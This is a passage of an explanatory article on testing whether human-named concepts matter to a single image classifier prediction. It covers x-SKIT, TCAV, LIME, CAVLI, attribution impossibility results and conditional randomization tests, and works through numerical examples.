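# Testing which human concepts matter to a single classifier prediction, with control of false positives

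## What is being explained, and what would an error be?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the output of machine-learning models understandable to people. A concept is a property that a person names in ordinary words, such as "stripes" or "orange bill". Many methods for image classifiers explain a prediction by marking the pixels that contributed to it. Concept-based methods explain it in the user's own vocabulary instead, and a few recent ones include a hypothesis test that limits how often they report an unimportant concept as important.

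Suppose a classifier gives a lung nodule a high malignancy score, and a radiologist wants to know whether the nodule's size and spiculation (spiky lines running out from its edge) affected the score. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) use this case to motivate *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, which appeared at NeurIPS as *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*. A heatmap over the scan would not help much. It might show that the score depends on the patch containing the nodule, but size, outline and brightness are all in that patch. Teneggi and Sulam's test for a single prediction, x-SKIT, checks whether one named concept at a time changes the distribution of the classifier's output.

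### From an image to a concept score

The test needs access to the inside of the classifier, which has two parts. The encoder f turns an input x into an embedding h = f(x), a list of d numbers (often several hundred). The head g turns the embedding into one score per class, so the prediction is ŷ = g(f(x)). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split but uses h for the encoder. Because the head acts only on the embedding, we can see how the output would vary by changing h, without producing a new image.

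Much of the work on concepts uses CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images with their captions in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Training takes a batch of N images and their N captions and adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Images and text then share one space, so building a classifier takes little extra work. The user embeds "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and picks the label whose embedding is more similar to the image's. The text embeddings serve as the weights of a linear head. Teneggi and Sulam use such heads in their experiments on photographs, though their tests allow any g.

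A concept also needs a vector in this space, and there are two ways to get one. One is to learn it from examples, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) do in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For "stripes", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the encoder, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of embeddings. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure returns a vector for any set of pictures, including a random one. The vector also depends on which random photographs are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that its variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number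 of random examples. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept.

With CLIP, the user can skip the pictures and use the text encoder's output for the word "stripes" as the concept vector. This takes much less work, but words can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the examples of "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete.

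Given a concept vector c_j, the concept score is the inner product z_j = ⟨c_j, h⟩. Suppose embeddings had only three dimensions and the encoder turned a photograph of a zebra into h = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Take three concept vectors of length 1:

| Concept | Vector c_j | Score z_j = ⟨c_j, h⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| stripes | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 |
| grass | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| water | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48 |

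If the head for "zebra" is linear with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), this photograph gets a class score of 0.48. A second photograph with embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) has the same stripes score, 0.8, but a class score of 0.96. Fixing one concept's score therefore still allows a range of embeddings and outputs. This range is the source of randomness in a test of a single input, even though the classifier always returns the same answer for that input.

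Teneggi and Sulam read z_j as the amount of concept j in the embedding. This reading can fail badly with CLIP vectors. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) compared photographs of birds of the same species in which a body part was either present or absent. The average CLIP score for the part was 15.58 when it was present and 15.61 when it was absent, and in half of the trials the photographs without the part scored higher. Birds of a species that lacks the part altogether scored 12.73, so the score seems to have depended far more on the species than on whether the part was present.

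According to *Hide and Seek* (2026), CLIP's image and text embeddings cluster around different centres, which adds an offset to every raw inner product between an image and a word. For a given word, the offset is the same across images, so it does not change how images rank on a single concept. Comparing the raw scores of two different concepts is less reliable because the offset can differ between words.

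This is a particular concern for the radiologist, because Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was weak at detecting tumours in lymph node images when it had no task-specific training. A test that uses z_j is about a score, and the user has to check separately whether the score called "spiculation" tracks spiculation.

### One prediction or many, chosen concepts or found ones

A local explanation concerns one input, and a global explanation concerns a population, such as all images of a class. The method of Kim and colleagues is global because it gives a single number for stripes and the class "zebra". The two kinds of explanation can differ. Teneggi and Sulam suggest that "fishing" may be unimportant for the class "English springer" (a breed of dog) in general but still matter for one picture of a springer in water. The radiologist's question is local because it concerns one patient's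 scan.

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against answering the local question by listing the concepts with the highest scores, because a concept's value does not measure its influence on the prediction. For example, a photograph can be full of grass even though the class score would have been the same without any.

Concepts also differ in where they come from. Kůr and colleagues distinguish methods that start from concepts a user specifies from methods that discover concepts. A discovery method searches for a set of components from which it can reconstruct the embeddings with little error, and people then try to name each component by looking at typical images for it. Discovery may find concepts nobody thought to ask about, but it can also return components that are irrelevant to anyone's questions. A radiologist who wants to know about spiculation needs a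 method that lets users specify the concept.

Teneggi and Sulam argue that users should choose the concepts, since physicians, patients, developers and regulators may each want different terms. They test short lists of about 20 concepts. They concede that a concept the user picks may be poorly represented in the model's embeddings, or may not be the most informative one for the task.

### Null hypotheses, errors and power

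A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data might contradict. Here the null is that the concept makes no difference. For a population of scans, the null could be that the malignancy score is independent of the spiculation score, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

Suppose a tester has 200 scans and finds a correlation between the two scores. To see how large a correlation chance alone would give, the tester shuffles the spiculation scores among the scans 999 times and recomputes the correlation each time. If 12 of the shuffles give a correlation at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. Small p-values are unlikely if the null is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the formal requirement that, under the null, the probability of p ≤ δ is at most δ for every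 threshold δ between 0 and 1.

The tester picks a threshold in advance, the significance level α, and rejects the null if p ≤ α. Here the tester would reject the null and call spiculation important at α = 0.05, but not at α = 0.01. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, or false positive, and the requirement on p-values caps its probability at α.

People often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training make mistakes such as taking the p-value for the probability that the null is true, or a significant result for a large effect. A p-value of 0.013 does not mean that spiculation has a 98.7% chance of mattering, or that it matters much.

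Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false, which here means finding a concept that does matter. A test that never rejects has no false positives but also no power, so a cap on Type I errors is of little use alone. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) uses the textbook values of power 0.80 and α = 0.05, which make a rejection 16 times as likely when there is an effect as when there is none.

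Suppose a user tests 20 concepts, of which 4 matter. On average, the tests find 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 of those and wrongly flag 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 of the others. One in five flagged concepts is then a false positive, even though each test has a false positive rate of only 5%. The expected share of false findings among all findings is the false discovery rate, and controlling it requires a further correction.

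*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that an ordinary test guarantees its cap on false alarms only if the plan was fixed in advance. A tester who keeps adding scans until p drops below 0.05 loses that guarantee. Sequential tests, such as x-SKIT, allow the tester to check the results along the way.

### Independence, and independence given other concepts

A test is needed even with a linear head. Teneggi and Sulam prove that in three or more dimensions, a concept can matter even when its vector c is perpendicular to the weight vector w, so that ⟨w, c⟩ = 0, and can fail to matter when the two vectors are not perpendicular.

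For example, suppose all embeddings have length 1 and are spread evenly in every direction, with c = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0). These vectors are perpendicular, but the concept score and the output are still dependent. A concept score of 1 forces the other coordinates to 0, so the output must be 0, while a concept score of 0 allows any output from −1 to 1.

For the converse, take w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is not perpendicular to c, and a population of two embeddings, roughly (0.5, −0.375, 0.78) and (−0.5, 0.375, 0.78). The output is 0 for both, so it does not depend on the concept score. Dependence is determined by the distribution of the embeddings as well as the angle between w and c.

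Concepts also travel together. In Teneggi and Sulam's example, "stick" may be related to the prediction "dog" only because dogs, with their tails and paws, turn up in pictures with sticks. Some invented numbers make this concrete, with tails alone:

- Half of all photographs show a tail. The dog score is high in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest, with or without a stick.
- Sticks appear in 60% of the photographs with a tail and in 10% of those without.

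The dog score is then high in about 79% of photographs with a stick and about 35% of those without one. With enough data, "stick" would count as important under a test of plain independence. But once we know whether there is a tail, knowing whether there is a stick gives no further information about the score.

This is conditional independence. Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, if the distribution of A given both B and C is the same as its distribution given C alone. The radiologist's question probably has this form too. Large nodules may tend to be spiculated, so it is useful to know whether spiculation affects the score beyond what size accounts for.

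### The cost of a false positive

Suppose a test wrongly reports that spiculation mattered to the malignancy score, when the score came from something irrelevant, such as a mark left by the scanner. The radiologist knows that spiculation is a sign of cancer, so the explanation makes the model's reasoning look like their own. They then have less reason to question an unreliable score.

Some evidence suggests that doctors respond to this sort of input. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, radiologists who consulted a correct suggestion had a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis, and those who consulted an incorrect one had a 72% chance of an incorrect diagnosis. They often opened the heatmap before looking at the suggestion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the diagnoses 76 dermatologists made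 when given AI predictions alone with those they made when explanations were added. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations, but 20 of the 76 did worse. Neither study isolates the harm done by a false claim about a concept, but together they make it hard to argue that doctors ignore explanations.

If an audit wrongly reports that a classifier's output depends on skin colour, the developer may retrain or withdraw the model for a fault it does not have, leaving the real cause of a disparity in place. A false negative may well be worse, because a biased model then passes the audit. The significance level does not limit false negatives. A test with α = 0.05 can miss a real dependence on skin colour nine times in ten and still have a false positive rate of at most 5%, so a failure to reject does not show that the model is free of this dependence.

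## What do LIME, gradient and concept scores say about a prediction, and what do they leave out?

Most methods for explaining an image classifier return scores and leave the user to decide which ones are large enough to matter. The best known are LIME, which scores regions of an image, Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap, and TCAV, which scores concepts. TCAV includes a significance test, but it doesn't test the null hypothesis the radiologist needs.

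### Scoring regions with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain the score of one image for one class, LIME takes these steps:

1. Split the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, and grey out a random set of superpixels in each.
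3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the class score.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image and σ controls how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from which superpixels are visible, counting heavily weighted copies more and using at most K superpixels.

The linear model, called a surrogate, approximates the classifier near this image. Its coefficients are the explanation, and a large positive coefficient marks a patch that raises the class score. LIME's code uses 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies by default, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

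A linear surrogate can miss how patches jointly affect a score. Suppose an image has two superpixels, a zebra's head and its body, and the zebra score is 0.9 if both are visible and 0.1 otherwise. If all four possible copies have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each patch a coefficient of 0.4, with an intercept of −0.1. It predicts 0.3 for the head alone, but the classifier's score is 0.1. The two coefficients don't show that the score rises only when both patches are visible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a very non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation, even close to the input, and suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the masked copies.

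The patches also limit what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the image. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists zebra stripes among the patterns that interfere with how the algorithm forms superpixels. Photographs with grey holes are also unrealistic, so LIME's scores partly depend on how the classifier reacts to grey.

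### Where gradients come in

LIME and gradients both describe how a classifier behaves near one input. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes by a tiny amount, and computing it normally requires access to the model's internals. LIME makes large changes to the input and needs only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on random forests of 1,000 decision trees. A forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and would be useless as an explanation.

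One variant of LIME does agree with a gradient method. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. The gradient method is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. The variant, C-LIME, fits an ordinary linear model to the classifier's outputs at such noisy inputs. Write F for the whole classifier, a for a noisy input and Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, both methods converge to

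Σ⁻¹ cov(a, F(a))

as the number of noisy inputs grows. For example, take a model with a single input and output F(a) = a², and explain it at a = 3. The gradient is 2a, which averages to 6 over noise centred on 3. The best straight line through the noisy points also has a slope of 6.

The proof requires continuous features and Gaussian noise, with no distance weights and no limit on the number of features. LIME for images meets none of these conditions; its features are patches, called superpixels, that are either visible or grey. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) found a looser connection for images. When LIME uses many masked copies, its coefficients are similar to integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real image. LIME and gradient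 methods can therefore give similar answers for images too, although LIME never computes a gradient.

Grad-CAM, described briefly in *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), uses the feature maps of a convolutional network, which are grids that record where the network detects each of its learned patterns. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map and averages it into one weight per map. The weighted sum of the maps is a heatmap of where the evidence for the class lies. The heatmap cannot separate properties that share a patch, as in the lung nodule example.

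### Conceptual sensitivity

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the method for which Kim and colleagues developed the concept vectors they learn from example pictures. It replaces pixels with concepts by taking the gradient along a concept vector. If c is a concept vector of length 1 and g(h) is the class score at embedding h, the conceptual sensitivity is

S(h) = lim (ε → 0) [g(h + εc) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h) · c.

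S is the rate at which the class score rises as the embedding moves towards the concept. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S is positive.

With a linear head, S is the same for every image. The zebra head with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a sensitivity of 0.6 to stripes, 0.64 to grass and 0.28 to water, so all three concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1. These numbers describe the head, not its prediction for a particular image. Teneggi and Sulam show that the output can depend on a concept even when its vector is perpendicular to the weights, so a sensitivity of zero does not mean that the concept is irrelevant.

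With a non-linear head, S does vary between images, but it is still only a rate of change. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that we cannot tell from a high value whether a move towards the concept would raise the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92. The TCAV score avoids the problem of scale by counting only signs, so it does not measure the size of the effect. De Santis and colleagues note that "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score for "golf ball" even if one contributes far more.

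### What TCAV's significance test tests

Since any set of pictures produces a concept vector, Kim and colleagues added a test to weed out meaningless vectors. They train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures, and compute the TCAV score for each. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues report that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures.

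Both versions test how the concept's scores behave across training runs. Rejecting the null shows only that their average differs reliably from 0.5, or from the average for random vectors, not that the classifier's output depends on the concept. Neither version tests the prediction for a particular image.

The user also chooses the sample size, and with enough training runs almost any concept will pass. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The t-statistic is about 1.1 after 30 runs, which is not significant, but about 4.5 after 500 runs, which is highly significant, although the classifier and the concept are the same.

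*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens. It tested TCAV on GoogLeNet, a standard image network, using concepts that seem unrelated to the class, namely textures for "great white shark" and colours for "apron". Every pair was significant under TCAV's test, even after a correction for the number of tests.

Their alternative, RCAV, scores a concept by moving the embedding a fixed distance along the concept vector and recording the change in the class probability, which captures non-linear effects that a gradient misses. RCAV also changes the test. It uses a permutation test like the one with the shuffled spiculation scores, but shuffles the labels that mark which pictures show the concept and trains a new vector each time. The scores of these vectors form a null distribution for the real score. At a threshold of 0.05, RCAV flagged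 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests, and none after correction.

Pfau and colleagues also combined each score with each test. These are the false positive rates for textures and sharks, before correction:

| Score | t-test | Null from random directions | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| RCAV | 93% | 40% | 13% |

The t-test works poorly with either score. Pfau and colleagues explain that scores from shuffled labels are not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary. A better test alone is not enough, since TCAV's score still produced 60% false positives with the permutation test.

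These rates are rough. Nobody knows that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of the "false" positives could be real. The number of tests also seems small. Three textures at five layers would make 15 tests, and every percentage in the table fits that number. RCAV's 13% would then be two tests out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

Schrouff and colleagues give a cleaner example. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green at random, so colour gave no information about orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. Yet colour was significant under TCAV's test in two of the network's three layers. The network's embeddings still encoded colour, so there was a vector for it, and small but consistent gradients along that vector were enough to make the result significant.

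Pfau and colleagues also tested the scores for single images. They trained a network on slides of lymph node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones, so that it would learn to use contrast as a cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction moved. RCAV's scores correctly identified the more sensitive of two images 92% of the time. TCAV's gradient did so 45% of the time in the main comparison, which is no better than chance, and 68% to 70% at three other layers. So a score for one image can track a real effect quite well. But RCAV's permutation test applies only to the score for a whole dataset, so the user gets no p-value for a single image.

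### CAVLI: joining LIME and TCAV for one image

Shukla, Bharati and Turk (2023) proposed *CAVLI* to score a concept for one image. The idea is that a decision depends on a concept if the regions that matter to the decision are also the ones associated with the concept.

CAVLI masks superpixels at random, as LIME does, and fits two surrogates to the same masked copies. The class surrogate predicts the classifier's output from the visible patches, so it is ordinary LIME. The concept surrogate predicts the conceptual sensitivity S of each copy. CAVLI then computes γ, the Pearson correlation between the coefficients of the two surrogates, which runs from −1 to 1. The Concept Dependency Score (CDS) is γ multiplied by the sensitivity of the unmasked image:

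CDS = γ · S.

Shukla and colleagues read a high score as strong dependence on the concept, but the product of two negative numbers is also positive. Suppose an image has three patches with class coefficients 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Concept coefficients | γ | S | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concept B | −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Concepts A and B both get a CDS of 0.5, although moving towards A raises the class score and moving towards B lowers it. The two sets of regions match for A and are opposed for B. An average over many images can include both cases, and the published averages do not separate them.

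It is also doubtful that the concept surrogate locates the concept. S is a gradient of the class score, so a patch gets a large coefficient if hiding it changes that gradient, whether or not the concept is visible there. With a linear head and raw class scores, S is the same for every masked copy, so all the surrogate's coefficients are zero and γ is undefined. Shukla and colleagues presumably worked with class probabilities, since they used the penultimate layer of each network, which normally feeds a linear layer.

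Their main experiment averages the CDS over 100 images per class and compares it with TCAV. These are the results for "zebra", with the CDS first and the TCAV score second:

| Concept | GoogleNet | ResNet | InceptionNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.17 / 0.78 | 0.23 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.84 |
| Grassland | 0.26 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.71 |
| Indoor | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.48 | −0.13 / 0.43 |
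| Horse | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.35 |

The paper's text does not match these numbers. It says that stripes had the highest CDS for GoogleNet and ResNet, but in the table grassland is higher for both. It says that grassland had the stronger association for InceptionNet, but the table gives stripes 0.45 and grassland 0.21. Swapping the CDS values of stripes and grassland would resolve all three conflicts, so the paper may have mixed them up. The text also says that "indoor" scored lowest for GoogleNet, but "horse" is lower in the table, and the swap would not fix that.

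*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the CAVLI paper's first author, repeats the table and the conflicting text unchanged, so it remains unclear which is right. Even a clear match with TCAV would be weak support for CAVLI, because TCAV readily flags irrelevant concepts.

A second experiment used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Shukla and colleagues trained a smile detector on a sample that overrepresented smiling women and unsmiling men, to see whether the CDS would pick up the bias. The average scores were:

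| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Not smiling | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The paper interprets the highest value, for smiling women, as consistent with the bias in the data. That may be right, but all four values are far smaller than most of the zebra values, and the paper doesn't report how much the four would vary by chance. Readers therefore can't tell whether chance alone could explain the difference between 0.013 and 0.004, or between either value and zero.

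Shukla adds a limitations section in the thesis and concedes there that overlap shows association, not causation. If skin colour and a smile occupy the same part of a face, both can get a high CDS even if only one affects the output.

### Integrated gradients for concepts

Two other methods score a concept for one image by adding up gradients along a path. One is Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), from Schrouff and colleagues. Its path is a straight line from a baseline embedding to the image's embedding, and the score is the part of the output's change that comes from movement along the concept vector. One of their baselines subtracts some amount λ of the concept vector c from the image's embedding h. With that baseline, the ICS is the difference in output, g(h) − g(h − λc).

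For the zebra photograph with embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), removing all of the stripes leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and lowers the class score from 0.48 to 0, so the ICS of stripes is 0.48. The ICS is easier to interpret than a gradient, but the new embedding has length 0.6, while the embeddings in that example have length 1. No photograph would produce it, so the head is scoring an input it would never receive in use. The user also has to choose the baseline, and Schrouff and colleagues expect the best choice to differ between applications.

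Schrouff and colleagues also suggest a permutation test for a single image. It compares the concept's score with the scores of vectors trained on shuffled labels, much as RCAV does for a dataset.

De Santis and colleagues' own method, Visual-TCAV, uses feature maps to build a map of where the network detects a concept. It then computes integrated gradients for the class and adds up those that fall inside the map and in channels related to the concept. In one example, a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. The method keeps only positive contributions, so it does not show evidence against a class.

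De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV on networks for which they could estimate how much each concept mattered. They used photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, some stamped with a letter for their class, such as "Z" for zebra. They trained five networks on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images had a stamp. They then tested the networks on images stamped with the wrong letter, so a network that relied on the stamps would lose accuracy. Visual-TCAV's scores broadly followed accuracy. TCAV gave high scores to both stamps and objects for most of the networks trained with stamps, even though those networks differed in how much they relied on each.

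The network trained only on stamped images had learned to classify any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" a very low score. This is good evidence that the scores respond to large differences in importance, but a user still can't tell from it how high an irrelevant concept might score.

### Surrogates built from concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A post-hoc version adds this step to an existing classifier. It computes the concept scores z_j from the encoder's embeddings and fits a simple model, usually linear, that predicts the class from the scores. In a linear model, each concept has a weight, and its contribution to a single prediction is that weight times its score.

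The weights describe the surrogate, and they depend on which concepts are on the list. In the zebra head example, with the same vectors for stripes, grass and water, if embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, a surrogate that uses stripes and grass fits best with a weight of 0.6 for stripes. One that uses stripes and water gives stripes a weight of 1.2 and water a weight of 1, and it reproduces the class score exactly for every image. The first photograph has a stripes score of 0.8, so stripes contribute 0.48 in the first surrogate and 0.96 in the second, although the classifier is the same.

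The problem remains even when a surrogate is accurate, since the surrogate with the larger weight is a perfect copy of the head. A surrogate's weights describe the model in use only if the surrogate replaces the original classifier. Otherwise, they describe a different function with similar outputs.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

A user might still hope to turn a good attribution score into a test by picking a cut-off. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for some popular methods no cut-off can work in general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

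- **Completeness:** the attributions of all features add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline distribution.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, which divides the output among the features using Shapley values from game theory.

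Suppose a user wants to know whether the output is flat in some feature near the input (the null hypothesis) or rises with it (the alternative), and decides from the attribution alone. Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the null among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the alternative is true. The theorem states that

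specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule that keeps false positives to 5% for every model can therefore guarantee at most 5% power. A user who ignored the attribution and rejected at random one time in 20 would do as well.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness makes the attribution equal to the output minus the baseline average. If the output is 0.7 and the baseline average is 0.2, the attribution is 0.5. The model could still be flat around the input or rise steeply through it, because the baseline average also depends on the model's outputs far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

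The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of models be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. The result does not hold for linear models, for which most attribution methods work well.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so attributions could still be informative for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tables of numerical data. On the three image datasets, every method was about as good as guessing. These experiments treated single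 pixels as features and used Gaussian noise instead of grey patches for LIME, so they provide little evidence about LIME with superpixels.

The theorem does not cover most concept scores either. Schrouff and colleagues state that ICS is not complete, and De Santis and colleagues say that their attributions do not add up across concepts. But both methods use a baseline that can be far from the input, so they share the weakness that the proof relies on.

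Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for a ten-feature model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a change of more than 1% in the output with no false positives and power above 90%.

### Why a score needs a null distribution

Whether GoogleNet's average CDS of 0.17 for stripes is high depends on the scores of concepts that make no difference. It would be strong evidence that stripes matter if those scores usually fell between −0.05 and 0.05, but unremarkable if they ranged from −0.3 to 0.3. Without that distribution, any cut-off has an unknown false positive rate, which may well change from one network or concept to the next. Ranking the concepts does not help, because one of them will come first even if none of them matters.

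The null distribution also has to match the question being tested. Shuffling the labels of the example pictures shows what scores a meaningless vector would get. A concept that scores higher than these has an unusual score for a direction in that embedding space, but this doesn't show that the output depends on the concept. x-SKIT tests the null hypothesis that, once the scores of some other concepts are fixed, also fixing this concept's score doesn't change the output's distribution.

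## What does it mean for a concept to matter to one prediction?

Statisticians first used this kind of null hypothesis for whole populations, for example to find which genes matter to a disease. Later work adapted it to single predictions and then to concepts, which changed what it means to "matter".

### Redrawing one variable and keeping the rest

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) considers an outcome Y, such as a disease, and a long list of variables X_1, …, X_p, such as genetic variants. Variable X_j is unimportant if Y is conditionally independent of it given all the other variables, Y ⊥ X_j | X_−j. To test this, we need to know how large a test statistic would be if X_j were unimportant, and textbook formulas for this can be badly wrong. In one of the paper's simulations, with 500 observations and 200 variables, the usual p-value from logistic regression fell below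 0.05 for an unimportant variable in 17% of the data sets.

Their conditional randomization test simulates the null instead:

1. Compute a statistic on the real data. Any measure of the link between X_j and Y will do.
2. Replace the values of X_j with random draws from its conditional distribution given the other variables, without looking at Y.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K simulated values.
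4. The p-value is (1 + the number of simulated values at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1).

The conditional randomization test differs from an ordinary permutation test in step 2. In the example with sticks and tails, the dog score is high in 79% of photographs with a stick and 35% of those without, a gap of 44 points. Shuffling the sticks among all the photographs would reduce the gap to about zero, so the real gap would look highly significant. The conditional randomization test instead assigns sticks at random, with a probability of 60% for each photograph with a tail and 10% for each photograph without one. These invented sticks appear alongside tails as often as the real ones do, so they also produce a gap of about 44 points. The real gap is then unremarkable, which is correct because once we know whether there is a tail, knowing about the stick doesn't help predict the score.

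The p-value is valid because the simulated values depend on the other variables but not on Y. If the null is true, the same holds for the real values, so the real data set and the K simulated ones have the same distribution. If there are no ties, the real statistic is then equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1. With K = 19, p equals 0.05 only when the real statistic ranks first, which happens one time in 20 under the null.

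The test makes no assumption about how Y depends on the variables, but it requires knowing the conditional distribution of X_j. Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) cites a theorem by Shah and Peters showing that, for continuous data, if a test of conditional independence limits false positives for every possible distribution, its power never exceeds its significance level. Candès and colleagues argue that knowing the distribution of the variables is often realistic, for instance when there is plenty of data without outcomes. Classifiers fit this case because unlabelled images are usually easy to find and the model supplies the outputs.

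The statistic can also come from a complicated model. *Black Box FDR* (Tansey, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network for the statistic in a search for mutations that predict how cancer cells respond to a drug. The null hypothesis still concerned a population of cell lines, so the test would not help a radiologist with one scan.

### From a population to one input

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, point out that we can't simply replace Y with the model's prediction. A neural network's output is a deterministic function of all its inputs. Changing one pixel while holding the others fixed nearly always changes the output, even if only in the fourth decimal place. Conditional independence is therefore false for every pixel, and the user learns nothing from rejecting it.

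Their alternative is to test whether the observed output is surprising. They redraw a patch of the image many times from a distribution that depends only on the rest of the image, and run the classifier on each version. The null hypothesis is that the real patch does not tend to produce higher scores than the redrawn ones. The p-value again comes from counting how many redraws score at least as high as the original.

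For photographs, Burns and colleagues redraw patches with an inpainting model, which fills a hole in an image with plausible content. Because this is slow, they also developed a faster, approximate test that needs only one redraw per patch. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME marked only the left one as important, a result that a person looking at the photograph could easily have accepted. The faster test marked only the right one. Replacing the right impala greatly reduced the probability of "impala", while replacing the left one hardly changed it.

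But the result depends on what replaces the patch. In a photograph of an airship, the classifier gave the right class a probability of 0.970. Replacing the airship lowered this to 0.052. Replacing an arbitrary patch of sky lowered it to 0.811, and the test marked the sky as important too. Burns and colleagues attribute the sky result to the inpainting model, which had filled the hole with something unrealistic. A claim about importance is relative to some distribution of replacements, and it can be misleading if the classifier would never receive such replacements in use.

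### Fixing any set of features

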